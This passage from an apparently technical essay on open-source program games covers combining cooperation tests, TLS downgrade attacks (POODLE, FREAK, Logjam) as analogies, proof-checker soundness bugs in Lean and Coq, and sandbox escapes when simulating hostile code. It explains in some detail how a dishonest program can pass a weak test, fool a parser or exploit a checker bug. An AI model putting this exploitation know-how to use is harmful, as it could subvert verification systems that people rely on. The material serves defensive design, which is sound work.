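Running costs make the objection stronger, but they also give PrudentBot a role. Suppose one proof search costs c, so that FairBot pays c and PrudentBot, which runs two, pays 2c. Suppose also that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, which is still unproven for finite searches. If k is the share of CooperateBots and p the share of PrudentBots, with FairBots making up the rest, the average payoffs are:

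- CooperateBot: 3 − 3p
- FairBot: 3 − c
- PrudentBot: 3 + k − 2c

All three earn the same score when p = c/3 and k = c. With c = 0.03, that means 1% PrudentBots, 3% CooperateBots and 96% FairBots, each earning 2.97 points. A DefectBot would earn only 1.09. The few PrudentBots are enough to stop the CooperateBots from spreading, and the extra points they take from CooperateBots offset the points they lose on their second search.

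Under replicator dynamics, a small disturbance to this balance slowly grows, and the three programs take turns increasing. CooperateBots spread when PrudentBots are scarce, PrudentBots then exploit them, and FairBots replace the PrudentBots once few CooperateBots are left. DefectBots could also profit from a surge of CooperateBots. But while FairBots are common, DefectBots earn about 2 points less than everyone else and die out much faster than PrudentBots, so PrudentBots will usually be the first to exploit the surge.

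PrudentBot refuses to cooperate with CooperateBots, but it loses c points to a second proof search. By the same equations, a single developer scores more with PrudentBot than with FairBot only if k, the share of encounters that are with CooperateBots, is greater than c.

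## Combining several tests in one program

A developer who has chosen which schemes to support still has to decide how several recognizers lead to one action. The examples below build up a multi-scheme agent called M. Its first version has three recognizers:

```
def act(counterpart_code, my_code):
    if counterpart_code == my_code:
        return "C"
    if counterpart_code in ACCEPTED:
        return "C"
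    if find_proof("counterpart(me) == C", budget=k):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

The program M combines three tests: CliqueBot's comparison, a check against a list of accepted texts, and FairBot's proof search. In the proof search, `me` stands for the whole of M, including the other two tests.

### Any, all, or in order

This version of M cooperates if any test passes. It could instead require every test to pass, or run the tests in order and let one of them veto cooperation.

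| Rule | M cooperates with | What makes M safe |
|---|---|---|
| Any test passes | Every counterpart that at least one test accepts | Every test is sound |
| All tests pass | Only counterparts that every test accepts | At least one test is sound |
| A veto, then any test | Counterparts that escape the veto and pass at least one test | Every accepting test is sound |

Requiring all three of M's tests would be a mistake, because M would then cooperate only with its own copies, and only if they were also on its list. The "all" rule is useful when the tests check different things, as PrudentBot's do. PrudentBot's DefectBot test isn't sound on its own, since CliqueBot passes it but defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot is still safe, because it also requires a proof that the other program will cooperate with it.

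Under the "any" rule, if every test finishes, the order of the tests affects only M's running time, so M should compare texts before it starts a long proof search. Once a test can return D, the order can also change M's action. For example, if M runs the proof search before its veto against CooperateBot, the search accepts CooperateBot and M never reaches the veto.

### The safety rule

A recognizer is sound relative to M if whatever it accepts cooperates with M itself. If all of M's recognizers are sound in this sense, and M cooperates only when at least one of them accepts, no counterpart can exploit M:

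1. Suppose M cooperates with X. At least one recognizer must have accepted X.
2. That recognizer is sound relative to M, so X cooperates with M.
3. So X cannot be defecting while M cooperates.

Critch and colleagues use the same argument for FairBot. In a program that mixes "any" and "all", it is enough that every route to `return "C"` passes through at least one sound test.

The words "relative to M" matter because the same test can be sound in one program and unsound in another. Checking whether the counterpart's text matches CliqueBot's is sound in CliqueBot but not in M, because CliqueBot defects against M.

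However, M can safely list the text of the ε-grounded FairBot. That program either cooperates outright or copies M's action, which is C because the text is on the list. In the AXRP interview, Filan proposed a program of this kind that would accept its own text and the text of a simpler ε-grounded FairBot, and simulate every other program. He expected the list to help little in practice, because the other developer's text might differ by a few spaces.

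A recognizer can also be unsound because it asks about the wrong program. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which is FairBot with one name changed:

```
def act(counterpart_code, my_code):
    if find_proof("counterpart(FairBot) == C"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

JustBot cooperates if the counterpart provably cooperates with FairBot, whatever the counterpart does to JustBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text therefore gets 4 points by defecting against JustBot.

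That exploiter looks contrived, and Barasz and colleagues show that no modal agent can exploit JustBot. Modal agents respond only to behavior, and JustBot takes the same action as FairBot against every counterpart because both run the same search. M loses this protection if it uses JustBot's test and also does something that FairBot doesn't.

Suppose M adds PrudentBot's DefectBot test to JustBot's test, so that it defects against CooperateBot. M then plays a counterpart that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with CooperateBot. FairBot does, so the counterpart cooperates with FairBot and passes JustBot's test. DefectBot doesn't, so the counterpart defects against DefectBot and passes that test too. M therefore cooperates, but the counterpart defects because M defects against CooperateBot, and M gets 0. PrudentBot would have searched for a proof that the counterpart cooperates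 with PrudentBot, found none and defected.

A developer could easily make this mistake by pasting FairBot's code into M and leaving FairBot's text stored in that code. The search has to refer to the finished M.

A sound recognizer can also become unsound when the developer changes another part of M. Suppose M's list contains the program that cooperates only with agents that cooperate with CooperateBot. The entry is sound at first, because M's proof search makes M cooperate with CooperateBot. The developer then adds a veto so that M exploits CooperateBot. The listed program now defects against M, but M still finds its text on the list and cooperates. The developer therefore has to recheck the listed texts after every change. The proof search doesn't need this check, because `me` always refers to the current version of M.

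### Combinations in which a test has no effect

A developer might join FairBot's and PrudentBot's conditions with "or", hoping to get FairBot's coverage and PrudentBot's caution. Let A mean that M finds a proof that the counterpart cooperates with M, and let B mean that M finds a proof that the counterpart defects against DefectBot. FairBot's condition is A, and PrudentBot's is "A and B". The combined program cooperates if

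A or (A and B),

which is the same as A. If A is true, the first half is enough. If A is false, both halves are false. B never affects the result, so M is simply FairBot with an extra search, and it gets 3 points from CooperateBot instead of 4.

Barasz and colleagues prove that how two modal agents act against each other depends only on their logical conditions, not on how their developers wrote them. So no modal agent can treat this combination differently from FairBot. With finite searches, the two conditions are equivalent if both searches for A have the same budget. If PrudentBot's search for A has a larger budget than FairBot's, B matters only for counterparts whose proofs of cooperation are too long for FairBot's search.

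Combining FairBot's and CIMCIC's tests with "or" adds little to CIMCIC's test alone, because adding a few characters to a proof that the counterpart cooperates turns it into a proof of CIMCIC's conditional. In general, a strict test has no effect if M also cooperates with every counterpart that passes a more lenient version. To keep PrudentBot's safeguard, M must apply it to every route to cooperation, for example by running that check first and defecting if it fails.

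The form of the veto matters. An obvious choice is to defect if there is a proof that the counterpart cooperates with DefectBot:

```
    if find_proof("counterpart(DefectBot) == C"):
        return "D"
```

With unlimited proof searches, M loses FairBot's cooperation because of this line. To prove that M cooperates, FairBot has to prove that M's veto will not apply, which means proving that PA contains no proof that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. As we saw with PrudentBot, this requires the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove. So FairBot defects, and M then defects too.

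PrudentBot avoids this obstacle because it looks for a proof of good behavior, whereas the veto above relies on finding no proof of bad behavior.

A check of the counterpart's text also avoids the obstacle. Oesterheld suggests in the AXRP interview that an ε-grounded FairBot could start by defecting against any program that never looks at the other player's code, although he finds such conditions unsatisfying. In M, this would be the first test:

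```
    if never_reads_input(counterpart_code):
        return "D"
```

M now defects against the plain CooperateBot and gets 4 points. FairBot can prove that the veto doesn't apply to it, because the check is a short calculation on FairBot's own text. The veto will miss a CooperateBot that mentions its input without using it, but M then gets only 1 point less. Like any rule for exploiting CooperateBots, the veto is worth including only if there are enough of them.

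### Adding a simulation

M still defects against any cooperator that it can't prove things about. The developer can replace the final `return "D"` with the ε-grounded FairBot's rule:

```
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "C"
    return run(counterpart_code, my_code)
```

Filan found it "intuitively very compelling" to use a proof if there is one and simulate otherwise. M is no longer strictly safe, because a defector that escapes the veto can exploit M with probability ε.

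M still cooperates with FairBot, by almost the same proof that Oesterheld gave for the ε-grounded FairBot. The only step that needs a new argument is showing that PA proves that if FairBot cooperates with M, then M cooperates with FairBot. The veto doesn't apply to FairBot, so M returns C if any of its accepting tests passes. Otherwise, M either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's action, which is C by assumption. Since a proof that M cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, Löb's theorem then gives mutual cooperation.

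The new step doesn't depend on whether M's own proof search succeeds, so FairBot doesn't have to prove that any search fails. Critch's bounded theorem gives the same result for finite searches if FairBot's budget is large enough.

FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot, which has no proof test, so M doesn't need the proof test against FairBot. The proof test never changes M's action against any counterpart that M has time to simulate, because if M finds a proof that the counterpart cooperates with M, simulating the counterpart would also return C. The comparison with M's own text and the list of sound entries are redundant in the same way.

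These tests can save time. When two copies of M meet, comparing their texts immediately establishes cooperation, whereas simulation at ε = 0.01 takes an average of 100 runs per player. If the two versions differ in spacing or language, the proof test can establish cooperation instead. A proof that both cooperate would make both searches succeed, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

A proof can also replace a simulation that would take too long. If the counterpart does an hour of unrelated calculation before it returns C, a simulation with a one-minute limit would time out, but there may be a short proof that the counterpart eventually returns C.

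Once M can simulate, the text veto also helps it pass PrudentBot's DefectBot test. An ordinary ε-grounded FairBot fails this test if θ is above 1 − ε. M detects that the plain DefectBot never reads its input, so M always defects against DefectBot and passes the test for every θ, including θ = 1.

### Longer code is harder to prove things about

Every addition to M makes it longer, and a proof that M cooperates has to include M's code in some form, so the proof can exceed a counterpart's budget. Critch allows proofs to use abbreviations, so a long text has to appear only once, but its whole length still counts. If a FairBot has a budget of 100,000 characters and M's text is 150,000 characters, no proof about M will fit and FairBot will defect. M's length includes its list of accepted texts and any proof library in its code.

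Critch's solution is a budget that grows with the length of the counterpart's code. The program searches for proofs of up to

k + G(length of the counterpart's code)

characters, where G is an increasing function. Critch calls a program G-fair if a proof of the counterpart's cooperation within this budget is enough to make it cooperate. He proves that any two G-fair programs cooperate if G grows fast enough and both values of k are large enough.

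M's developer can give M such a budget but can't make other developers do the same. Filan therefore thinks a program likely to meet proof-based programs should be easy to prove things about.

A simple structure helps, as does a short text. Apart from the veto, each of M's tests either accepts the counterpart or passes it on to the next test. A proof that M cooperates then only needs to show that the veto doesn't apply, one test accepts, and the tests before it finish. If those tests could return D, the proof would also have to rule that out for each one.

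### Small costs add up in a chain of simulations

When M simulates a counterpart that simulates M in return, every copy of M in the chain repeats the proof search. Suppose two versions of M meet and their budgets are too small to find the proof of cooperation. At ε = 0.01, 99% of their games end within 459 runs, so to finish those games within a minute, M can spend only about 0.13 seconds on each search. At ε = 0.1, 44 runs are enough, which allows about 1.4 seconds per search, but M loses more against defectors.

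M could avoid most of these searches by storing the result. Every copy of M in the chain faces the same counterpart and searches for the same proof, so the first answer is also right for the others. Cooper and colleagues similarly store results to keep their programs from repeating identical simulations. For M, this works only if the software that runs the simulation can tell when the counterpart starts another copy of M.

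Errors also build up. Suppose each run has a small probability δ of wrongly returning D before it reaches the simulation, perhaps because a test times out. Every run above it then copies the D. If h is the probability that a chain between two versions of M returns C, then

h = (1 − δ)(ε + (1 − ε)h), so h = ε(1 − δ) / (ε + δ − εδ).

| Wrong rejections per run (δ) | Chance that a chain returns C, with ε = 0.01 |
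|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |

A test that is right 99% of the time therefore halves the rate at which each player cooperates. M's own design can cause such errors. Suppose M replaces the text veto with a single simulation of the counterpart against DefectBot, and defects if the counterpart cooperates. Another version of M will cooperate in that simulation with probability ε, so δ equals ε and about half the chains return D.

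Requiring cooperation in three separate simulations before M uses the veto would fix this, because δ would fall to ε³, or one in a million. The extra simulations take little compute, since DefectBot doesn't start any further runs.

### Two simulations are usually one too many

Simulations that can lead back to M are much more expensive. Suppose M runs the counterpart against itself twice, with different random numbers, and cooperates only if both runs return C. This would catch more counterparts that defect at random. But if the counterpart does the same, each run starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. The process is certain to stop only if

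2(1 − ε) ≤ 1,

which means that ε must be at least 1/2. Cooper and colleagues call the result of a smaller ε "a hydra of simulations".

We can also calculate how likely the programs are to stop. Let s be the probability that a run and all the simulations it leads to eventually finish. A run stops immediately with probability ε, and otherwise both of its simulations have to finish, so

s = ε + (1 − ε)s².

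The solutions are s = 1 and s = ε/(1 − ε), and the smaller one is the actual probability. The expected number of runs is 1/(2ε − 1) when ε is above 1/2, and infinite otherwise.

| ε | Probability of finishing | Expected runs for each player | M's expected payoff against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | Infinite | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 11% | Infinite | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 43% | Infinite | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 100% | Infinite | 0.5 |
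| 0.6 | 100% | 5 | 0.4 |
| 2/3 | 100% | 3 | 0.33 |

The payoff column assumes that the defector doesn't simulate M and escapes M's veto. Above ε = 2/3, defecting against M yields a higher payoff than cooperating with it, as with the ordinary ε-grounded FairBot. The only usable values of ε are therefore between 1/2 and 2/3, so at least half the time M cooperates without checking.

The limit is less strict when only one side runs two simulations. If the counterpart is an ordinary ε-grounded FairBot with the same ε, the number of runs doubles only at every other step. The condition becomes 2(1 − ε)² ≤ 1, so ε must be at least about 0.29, which is still too high for most uses. If the counterpart runs no simulations, M can safely run it any number of times.

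M could also run only one of its simulations, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues show that this works in a three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each program simulates one randomly chosen player and copies that player's action. Cooperation is then an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3. The method fails in games where a program has to punish whoever defected first, because a program can't tell from a single simulation whether the simulated player defected first or was punishing someone else.

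Cooper and colleagues use shared random numbers, which can make many simulations stop together, but both developers then have to build their programs around the same list of numbers. Oesterheld acknowledges in the AXRP interview that this need for coordination is a drawback of the method. A program that must cooperate without this coordination should therefore run at most one simulation that could lead back to itself.

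### How a clique can accept different programs

CliqueBots defect against M because they compare whole programs. If the members of a clique can still change their code, they can instead agree on a shared decision module and leave one part of each program free:

```
def act(counterpart_code, my_code):
    if shared_part(counterpart_code) == shared_part(my_code):
        return "C"
    return other_tests(counterpart_code, my_code)
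```

The function `shared_part` deletes the body of `other_tests` and returns everything else. In `other_tests`, one member might use FairBot's proof search, another might simulate the other program, and a third might always return D, as CliqueBot does with any program that isn't an exact copy of itself.

The comparison is sound relative to every member. If the two shared parts match, both programs contain the same `act` and `shared_part`, so the counterpart makes the same comparison, finds the same match and returns C before it reaches its own `other_tests`. The contents of `other_tests` therefore can't affect cooperation within the clique.

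This resembles Howard's suggestion of comparing only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. But checking that the counterpart contains the right module isn't enough, because a defector could include the module and ignore its output. Here the shared part covers the whole program except one function, so a defector can't insert a different action anywhere else.

The members still have to inspect `shared_part` carefully, because a mistake in the shared part exposes all of them to exploitation. A mistake in `other_tests` exposes only the member that uses it. In Python, for example, a dishonest developer could write text that ends the `other_tests` function early and then defines a second `act`, which would replace the first. If `shared_part` deleted that text too, the program would look like a member and then defect. To prevent this, `shared_part` must parse each program and reject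 it if its free part contains more than the body of one function.

Suppose 30% of a program's encounters are with members of its clique, 20% are with FairBots, and the rest are with defectors. An ordinary CliqueBot averages 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 points. A member that uses FairBot's proof search in `other_tests` also cooperates with the FairBots, so it averages 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 points. However, it can't cooperate with any remaining original CliqueBots unless their developers replace them with programs that contain the new shared part.

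## Preventing counterparts from choosing the weakest test

A dishonest counterpart has to pass only one of M's tests, so its developer can read M's code and design it to pass the weakest one. Internet encryption has had a similar problem since the 1990s, because browsers and websites kept supporting old methods alongside new ones. Engineers have documented the resulting attacks and repairs in detail. The main difference is that the attacker in encryption is usually a third party who interferes with two honest programs.

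### How TLS chooses a method

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and it replaced an older one called SSL. A connection starts with a handshake between a client, such as a browser, and a server:

1. The client sends the highest version it supports and a list of cipher suites, which are combinations of cryptographic methods.
2. The server picks a version and a suite that it supports too.
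3. The two sides exchange key material and compute a shared secret.
4. Each side sends a check code computed from the secret and all the handshake messages it has seen. If someone changed a message on the way, the codes don't match and the connection ends.

The handshake should pick the strongest method that both sides support. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Messy State of the Union* that a client that accepts only strong methods should then be safe even if the server also supports weak ones.

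However, an attacker who gets both sides to choose a breakable method in step 2 can also forge the check codes in step 4. Bhargavan's *no more downgrades* lists five attacks, all within little more than a year, that moved TLS connections to weaker cryptography. Three of them, POODLE, FREAK and Logjam, have close parallels in a program like M.

### POODLE: making the strong method fail

Some old servers broke off the handshake when a client offered a version they didn't recognize. Browsers worked around this by retrying with older versions, down to SSL 3.0 if necessary. Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014) call this the "downgrade dance" in *This POODLE Bites*. An attacker who controls the network can block every attempt until the browser offers SSL 3.0. The check codes don't reveal the attack, because nobody altered the last handshake.

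A flaw in SSL 3.0 then lets the attacker recover a login cookie with about 256 requests per byte, or roughly 5,000 requests for a 20-byte cookie. A script in the victim's browser can send them. When Google's *This POODLE bites* (2014) announced the flaw, SSL 3.0 was almost 18 years old and nearly all browsers still supported it.

M itself downgrades to a weaker test, simulation, when its proof search fails. A counterpart can deliberately make the search fail by being long or hard to analyze. With ε = 0.01, M loses only 0.01 points per encounter this way, as long as the counterpart acts the same in the simulation as in the real game. If M's last test looked for a keyword instead, M would lose a full point every time. So before adding a fallback, M's developer should ask what a defector could gain by reaching it.

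### FREAK: joining two methods badly

In the 1990s, US export rules limited the strength of cryptography in products sold abroad, so TLS included weakened "export" suites with 512-bit keys. The standard deprecated them in 2000, but many servers still offered them in 2015.

In the FREAK attack, the client asks for ordinary RSA encryption and the attacker changes the request to export RSA. The server replies with a signed 512-bit key. The client never asked for such a key and should reject it, but several TLS libraries accepted it. The attacker can then factor the key and impersonate the server. Factoring the key costs around $100, according to the security news site Threatpost. According to slides published by OSSIR (2015), 37% of servers with browser-trusted certificates offered export RSA in March 2015, and 6.5% did after the attack became public.

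This bug came from combining methods that were safe separately. Beurdouche and colleagues give a simplified example. In one method the client should receive message A and then B, and in another it should receive C and then D. To reuse code, a programmer may write a client that accepts A or C, followed by B or D. That client also accepts A followed by D, a sequence that belongs to neither method and may skip a security check.

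In tests of several libraries with invalid message sequences, Java's server code failed on 46 of 94 sequences, and the client code of Mono, a version of Microsoft's .NET, failed on 32 of 35. The client code of another library, GnuTLS, passed all 83.

The same mistake is easy to make in M. Suppose M contains PrudentBot's test and the clique test for matching shared parts, each of which has two conditions. A developer might merge them like this:

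```
if ((proves_cooperation or shared_parts_match) and
    (defects_against_DefectBot or free_part_is_one_function)):
    return "C"
```

Suppose a program always defects, but hides its second `act` function in the free part so that the shared parts seem to match. It fails the clique test because its free part contains too much, and it fails PrudentBot's test because it doesn't cooperate with M. But it passes the first half of the clique test and the second half of PrudentBot's, so M cooperates and gets 0. Each test should therefore be a separate function that returns one yes-or-no answer.

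### Logjam: signing too little

*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) describes Logjam, an attack that needs no such bug in the client. It targets Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which the two sides use a large prime number to agree on a secret.

1. The client offers ordinary Diffie-Hellman. The attacker changes the offer to the export version.
2. The server replies with a 512-bit prime and signs it. The signature covers the prime but not the name of the suite.
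3. The attacker changes the reply so that it names the ordinary suite. The client sees a valid signature on a short prime, and most browsers at the time accepted primes that short.
4. The attacker computes the secret and forges the check codes.

The last step takes about a minute, after a week of preparation for each prime. Because 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same prime, one week of preparation was enough to attack most of them. Similarly, if many developers copy one flawed recognizer, an attacker who finds the flaw could exploit all of their programs.

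Adrian and colleagues scanned 539,000 encrypted sites among the million most popular web domains and found that 8.4% supported the export version. Among all servers with browser-trusted certificates, they report the share as 3.4% in one part of the paper and 4.9% in another.

### How engineers repaired TLS

*TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015, RFC 7507) fixes the downgrade dance by having clients add a special value to their list of cipher suites whenever they retry with an older version. If a server recognizes the value and supports a newer version than the client now offers, it refuses the connection. Old servers ignore the value, so clients can still connect to them. The signal has no effect unless both sides implement it, and Moeller and Langley warn that it is no substitute for proper version negotiation.

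TLS 1.3 fixed the cause of Logjam by making the server sign the whole handshake, including the client's list of supported options as the server received it. If an attacker shortens the list, the signature won't match what the client sent. The server signs with its long-term key, so breaking the negotiated key exchange doesn't help the attacker forge the signature.

But an attacker could still push both sides down to TLS 1.2, where the old attacks work. Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues (2016), in *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols*, helped design a fix. The server puts its highest supported version into the random number it sends in every handshake. Older versions of TLS already sign this number, so the attacker can't change it. If a client that supports TLS 1.3 sees that the server does too, it stops any connection that is using TLS 1.2. The final standard, RFC 8446, uses a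 fixed marker for the same purpose.

The paper also defines what a protocol has to achieve. Each side has a configuration, which includes the methods it accepts and its preferences among them. Let Nego(A, B) be the method that configurations A and B lead to when nobody interferes. The protocol is downgrade secure for a given set of configurations if two sides that take part in the same session can complete it only with

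method = Nego(A, B),

even when an attacker controls the network (apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography). Bhargavan and colleagues prove this for SSH, a protocol for remote login, when both sides sign with public keys. TLS 1.0 to 1.2 generally don't meet the definition unless the two sides restrict themselves to strong methods.

If a protocol is downgrade secure, supporting a weak method does no harm as long as the two sides would never choose it without interference. A server could keep an old method at the bottom of its list for old clients without putting new ones at risk. But nothing can protect two parties that both enable an entirely insecure method, because an attacker can impersonate each to the other.

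### When the counterpart is the attacker

A weak test at the end of M can still do harm, because the definition protects two honest sides from a third party, whereas in a program game the counterpart itself may be dishonest. It doesn't have to tamper with any messages, because it can be a program that fails M's strong tests and passes the weak one.

This is why the fallback signal and the version marker don't carry over. Both depend on one side honestly reporting that it supports something better. A program designed to make M use the weak test will omit that report.

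Signing the full lists carries over in part. It adds nothing in the idealized game, where each program reads the other's complete code. In practice the code may arrive over a network, where a third party could swap M's current version for an old one or remove a scheme from a published list. To prevent this, each side can sign a fingerprint of both complete programs and refuse to play if the other side's fingerprints differ from its own. This ensures that two honest programs reason about the same pair of texts, but it doesn't stop a dishonest program, which can also sign its own text.

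Requiring M to use the strongest shared scheme is less useful than it sounds. Under this rule, M looks up which schemes the counterpart supports, runs only the strongest test that applies, and defects if that test fails.

For example, suppose M has a sound proof test and a weak test that attackers can pass. In 60% of encounters, the counterpart is an honest program that supports both, but M's proof search runs out of time against a tenth of these. Another 5% are honest old programs that support only the weak scheme. The remaining 35% defect, and some of them are attackers who have learned to pass the weak test. If honest programs defect whenever M does, M's average payoffs are:

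| M's rule | Attackers are 5% of encounters | Attackers are 25% of encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate if either test passes | 2.25 | 2.05 |
| Strongest shared scheme, and attackers can pose as old programs | 2.13 | 1.93 |
| Strongest shared scheme, and attackers can't pose as old programs | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Proof test only | 2.08 | 2.08 |

If attackers can pose as old programs, the rule makes M worse off. M still gives them the weak test, and it no longer cooperates with honest programs that would have passed the weak test after the proof search timed out. The rule helps only if M can tell that a program is too new to need the weak test, perhaps through a trusted service that confirms its release date. Even then, M does better by accepting either test unless attackers make up more than 12% of encounters.

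### When to retire a scheme

The fix that carries over best is to remove the weak method. It doesn't rely on anyone's honesty, and M's developer can do it alone. Möller and colleagues note that in TLS, disabling SSL 3.0 on either side is enough to stop POODLE. But a counterpart that drops its own weak tests does nothing to protect M.

Designers never need to remove a sound recognizer to stop counterparts from choosing the weakest test, because no counterpart can pass a sound recognizer and then defect. Bhargavan and colleagues prove a similar result for encryption. An attacker gains nothing by influencing the choice of method if every method that a party might end up using authenticates the other side securely.

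Whether to keep an unsound test depends on how many defectors could pass it. In the example above, M gains cooperation from the weak test in 11% of encounters, 5% with old programs and 6% with programs that time out. If we ignore the resources needed to run it, the test is worth keeping only while the share of attackers is below 22%. Other people can quickly copy a published exploit, so M's developer should remove the test if the share of attackers could exceed that limit before the next chance to update M.

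M can keep some of its old partners after a test is removed. M's developer can collect the exact texts of the honest old programs, check that each would cooperate with the new M, and put them on M's list of accepted texts. An attacker can't match the list by imitating those programs' behavior. In the example, a complete list would give M 2.18 points however many attackers there are, more than the proof test gives alone. But like any list of texts, it no longer matches a partner whose code changes.

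The developer also has to delete the test itself. The clients vulnerable to FREAK no longer offered export suites but still contained code that accepted export keys. If M's published list of schemes omits the keyword test but some branch of M still runs it, an attacker who reads the code will find that branch.

Old methods rarely disappear on their own. Bhargavan and colleagues reported in 2016 that about 25% of web servers still supported export suites and 10% still supported SSL 2. Server operators had little reason to remove something that still worked for somebody. M's developer can avoid this by giving each unsound test an expiry date when adding it, and requiring a fresh estimate of the test's value to extend the date. "Keeping cooperation intact when either program is updated" discusses how much notice to give honest partners, but a test that attackers are already exploiting should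 be removed without waiting for a notice period to end.

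## Protecting the code that inspects other programs

A test that is sound on paper can still fail in practice because it is software that takes input from a possible adversary. A proof checker may accept an invalid proof, a parser may misread the counterpart's code, and a simulated program may take control of the computer that runs it. An adversary may also write a program that takes too long to inspect.

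### One false proof is enough

A proof checker with a soundness bug can accept a proof of a false statement. People usually demonstrate such a bug by proving False, a statement that is false by definition. Everything follows from False, so a few more lines are enough to prove any other statement, including "DefectBot cooperates".

Suppose FairBot's checker accepts a 5,000-character proof of False, and deriving that DefectBot cooperates with FairBot takes another 200 characters. FairBot tries every string within its budget, so with a budget of at least 5,200 characters it finds this proof and cooperates with DefectBot, even if DefectBot's developer doesn't know about the bug. A recognizer that only checks proofs supplied by the counterpart avoids such accidents, but anyone who knows about the bug can still exploit it.

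### Bugs in Coq and Lean

Coq (renamed Rocq in 2025) and Lean are proof assistants, programs that help people write and check formal proofs. Each has a kernel, a fairly small part of the software that checks every proof, no matter which tool wrote it. *Requirements on the Use of Coq*, a guide from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, distinguishes the kernel, which users have to trust, from extensions, which they should use only in ways that can't make the system inconsistent.

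The kernels have had bugs too. Coq's *critical-bugs.md* has more than 50 entries. One bug goes back to a feature from May 2006, and the developers didn't fix it until August 2019. Many are listed as unlikely to occur by chance, so a mathematician with honest proofs probably won't run into them, but a counterpart's developer may look for them on purpose.

Several recent bugs were in Rocq's guard checker, which checks that recursive definitions terminate. In Rocq and Lean, a proof of a statement is a program whose return type represents that statement. A program that called itself forever could have the return type for False without ever returning a value. Rocq Prover lists several fixes to the guard checker in version 9.1, from September 2025. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* describes another bug, in which the checker examined a function's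 calls to itself but missed calls between functions. Version 9.2 fixed it in March 2026.

Carneiro writes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. Lean 4 added features to the kernel, partly for speed, and these introduced some bugs.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel dropped some parameters of certain complicated types from an intermediate step, so it never checked them. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the mistake, but the proof sent its definitions straight to the kernel. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, and the developers had a fix within an hour of his report.

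AI also helped people find two other bugs in Lean that summer. Patrick Hulin found a kernel bug with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the notes for version 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026). In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean accepting a nonsensical proof because of a bug in a function outside the kernel that cuts up strings. The security firm had found the bug while testing GPT-5.6 on code review. Finding a flaw in a proof checker used to take rare expertise. Now that AI can help, M's developer should expect more counterparts to try.

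M's developer could avoid many of these bugs by using a simpler logic. The proofs in this field need only PA or something slightly stronger, and a checker for PA doesn't need complicated types or fast arithmetic on large numbers. But proofs get longer without these features, so fewer fit within a proof budget.

### Checking a proof twice

M can also require two different checkers to accept the same proof. Lean (2026) lists several kernels besides the official one, including nanoda, written in Rust, and Lean4Lean, written in Lean itself. Lean4Lean takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel, so a second check is practical.

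Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel in July 2026, because that part of it was translated from the official code. Nanoda did check the parameters that the official kernel missed, but the Collatz disproof also got past a week-old version of nanoda. Because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed, the old version wrongly accepted the expression that the official kernel never inspected. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

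An attacker can therefore combine two unrelated bugs in a single proof. Lean (2026) advised anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update both checkers. If M's developer updates only one, an attacker who knows the published bugs in the other needs to find only one more bug, in the updated checker.

Coq's bug list suggests that a second checker protects better against bugs in code it doesn't share with the first. Coq's separate checker, coqchk, uses code from the same folders as the kernel, according to the forum post *Coq trusted kernel code size*, but it leaves out the kernel's fast methods of evaluating expressions. Of the 19 evaluation bugs on the list, 16 didn't affect coqchk. Of the seven bugs in the rules about universes, which stop types from containing themselves, at least three affected both the kernel and coqchk.

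Running a second checker on honest proofs can also reveal bugs. Enrico Tassi found a bug in Coq by running coqchk on a large mathematics library.

A more ambitious defense is to prove that the checker is correct. Carneiro is attempting this for Lean4Lean and has already found one soundness bug. But he also found an error in his earlier proofs about Lean's logic and had to downgrade some theorems to conjectures. By Gödel's theorem, Lean can't prove its own soundness without extra assumptions.

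### Running a hostile program

The ε-grounded FairBot runs its counterpart's code, which may do more than choose between C and D. If that code escapes the simulation, it might change M's answer, steal data or attack other computers. The damage could be far greater than the 1 point M loses when a counterpart exploits it.

A sandbox is an environment that is supposed to prevent this. The library vm2 was a popular sandbox for JavaScript, but it ran untrusted code in the same process as the program it was protecting. Researchers repeatedly found ways out, and in 2023 its maintainer discontinued the project and recommended a library with stronger separation. M should run each simulation in a separate process or virtual machine, without access to the network or to M's files. A simple programming language also helps, because code in a language with no commands for opening files can reach them only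 through a bug in the interpreter.

Until version 8.19, a malicious file could make coqchk run arbitrary code while loading it, even though people use coqchk to check proofs they don't trust. So M's proof checkers need a sandbox as much as its simulations do.

Lean's *Comparator* tool combines these defenses. It uses a Linux sandbox, exports the proof to a file for checking, and can run nanoda as a second checker. This separation would have stopped the bug Hulin found, which works only if malicious code runs in the same process as the kernel. Lean (2026) identifies five soundness bugs among the fixes in version 4.33.0. Three don't affect Comparator users, and the other two affect them only if they don't also use a second checker such as nanoda.

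### Reading one program in two ways

M may use one parser to prove things about a counterpart and another to run it. If the parsers interpret the counterpart's source code differently, M has in effect tested two different programs.

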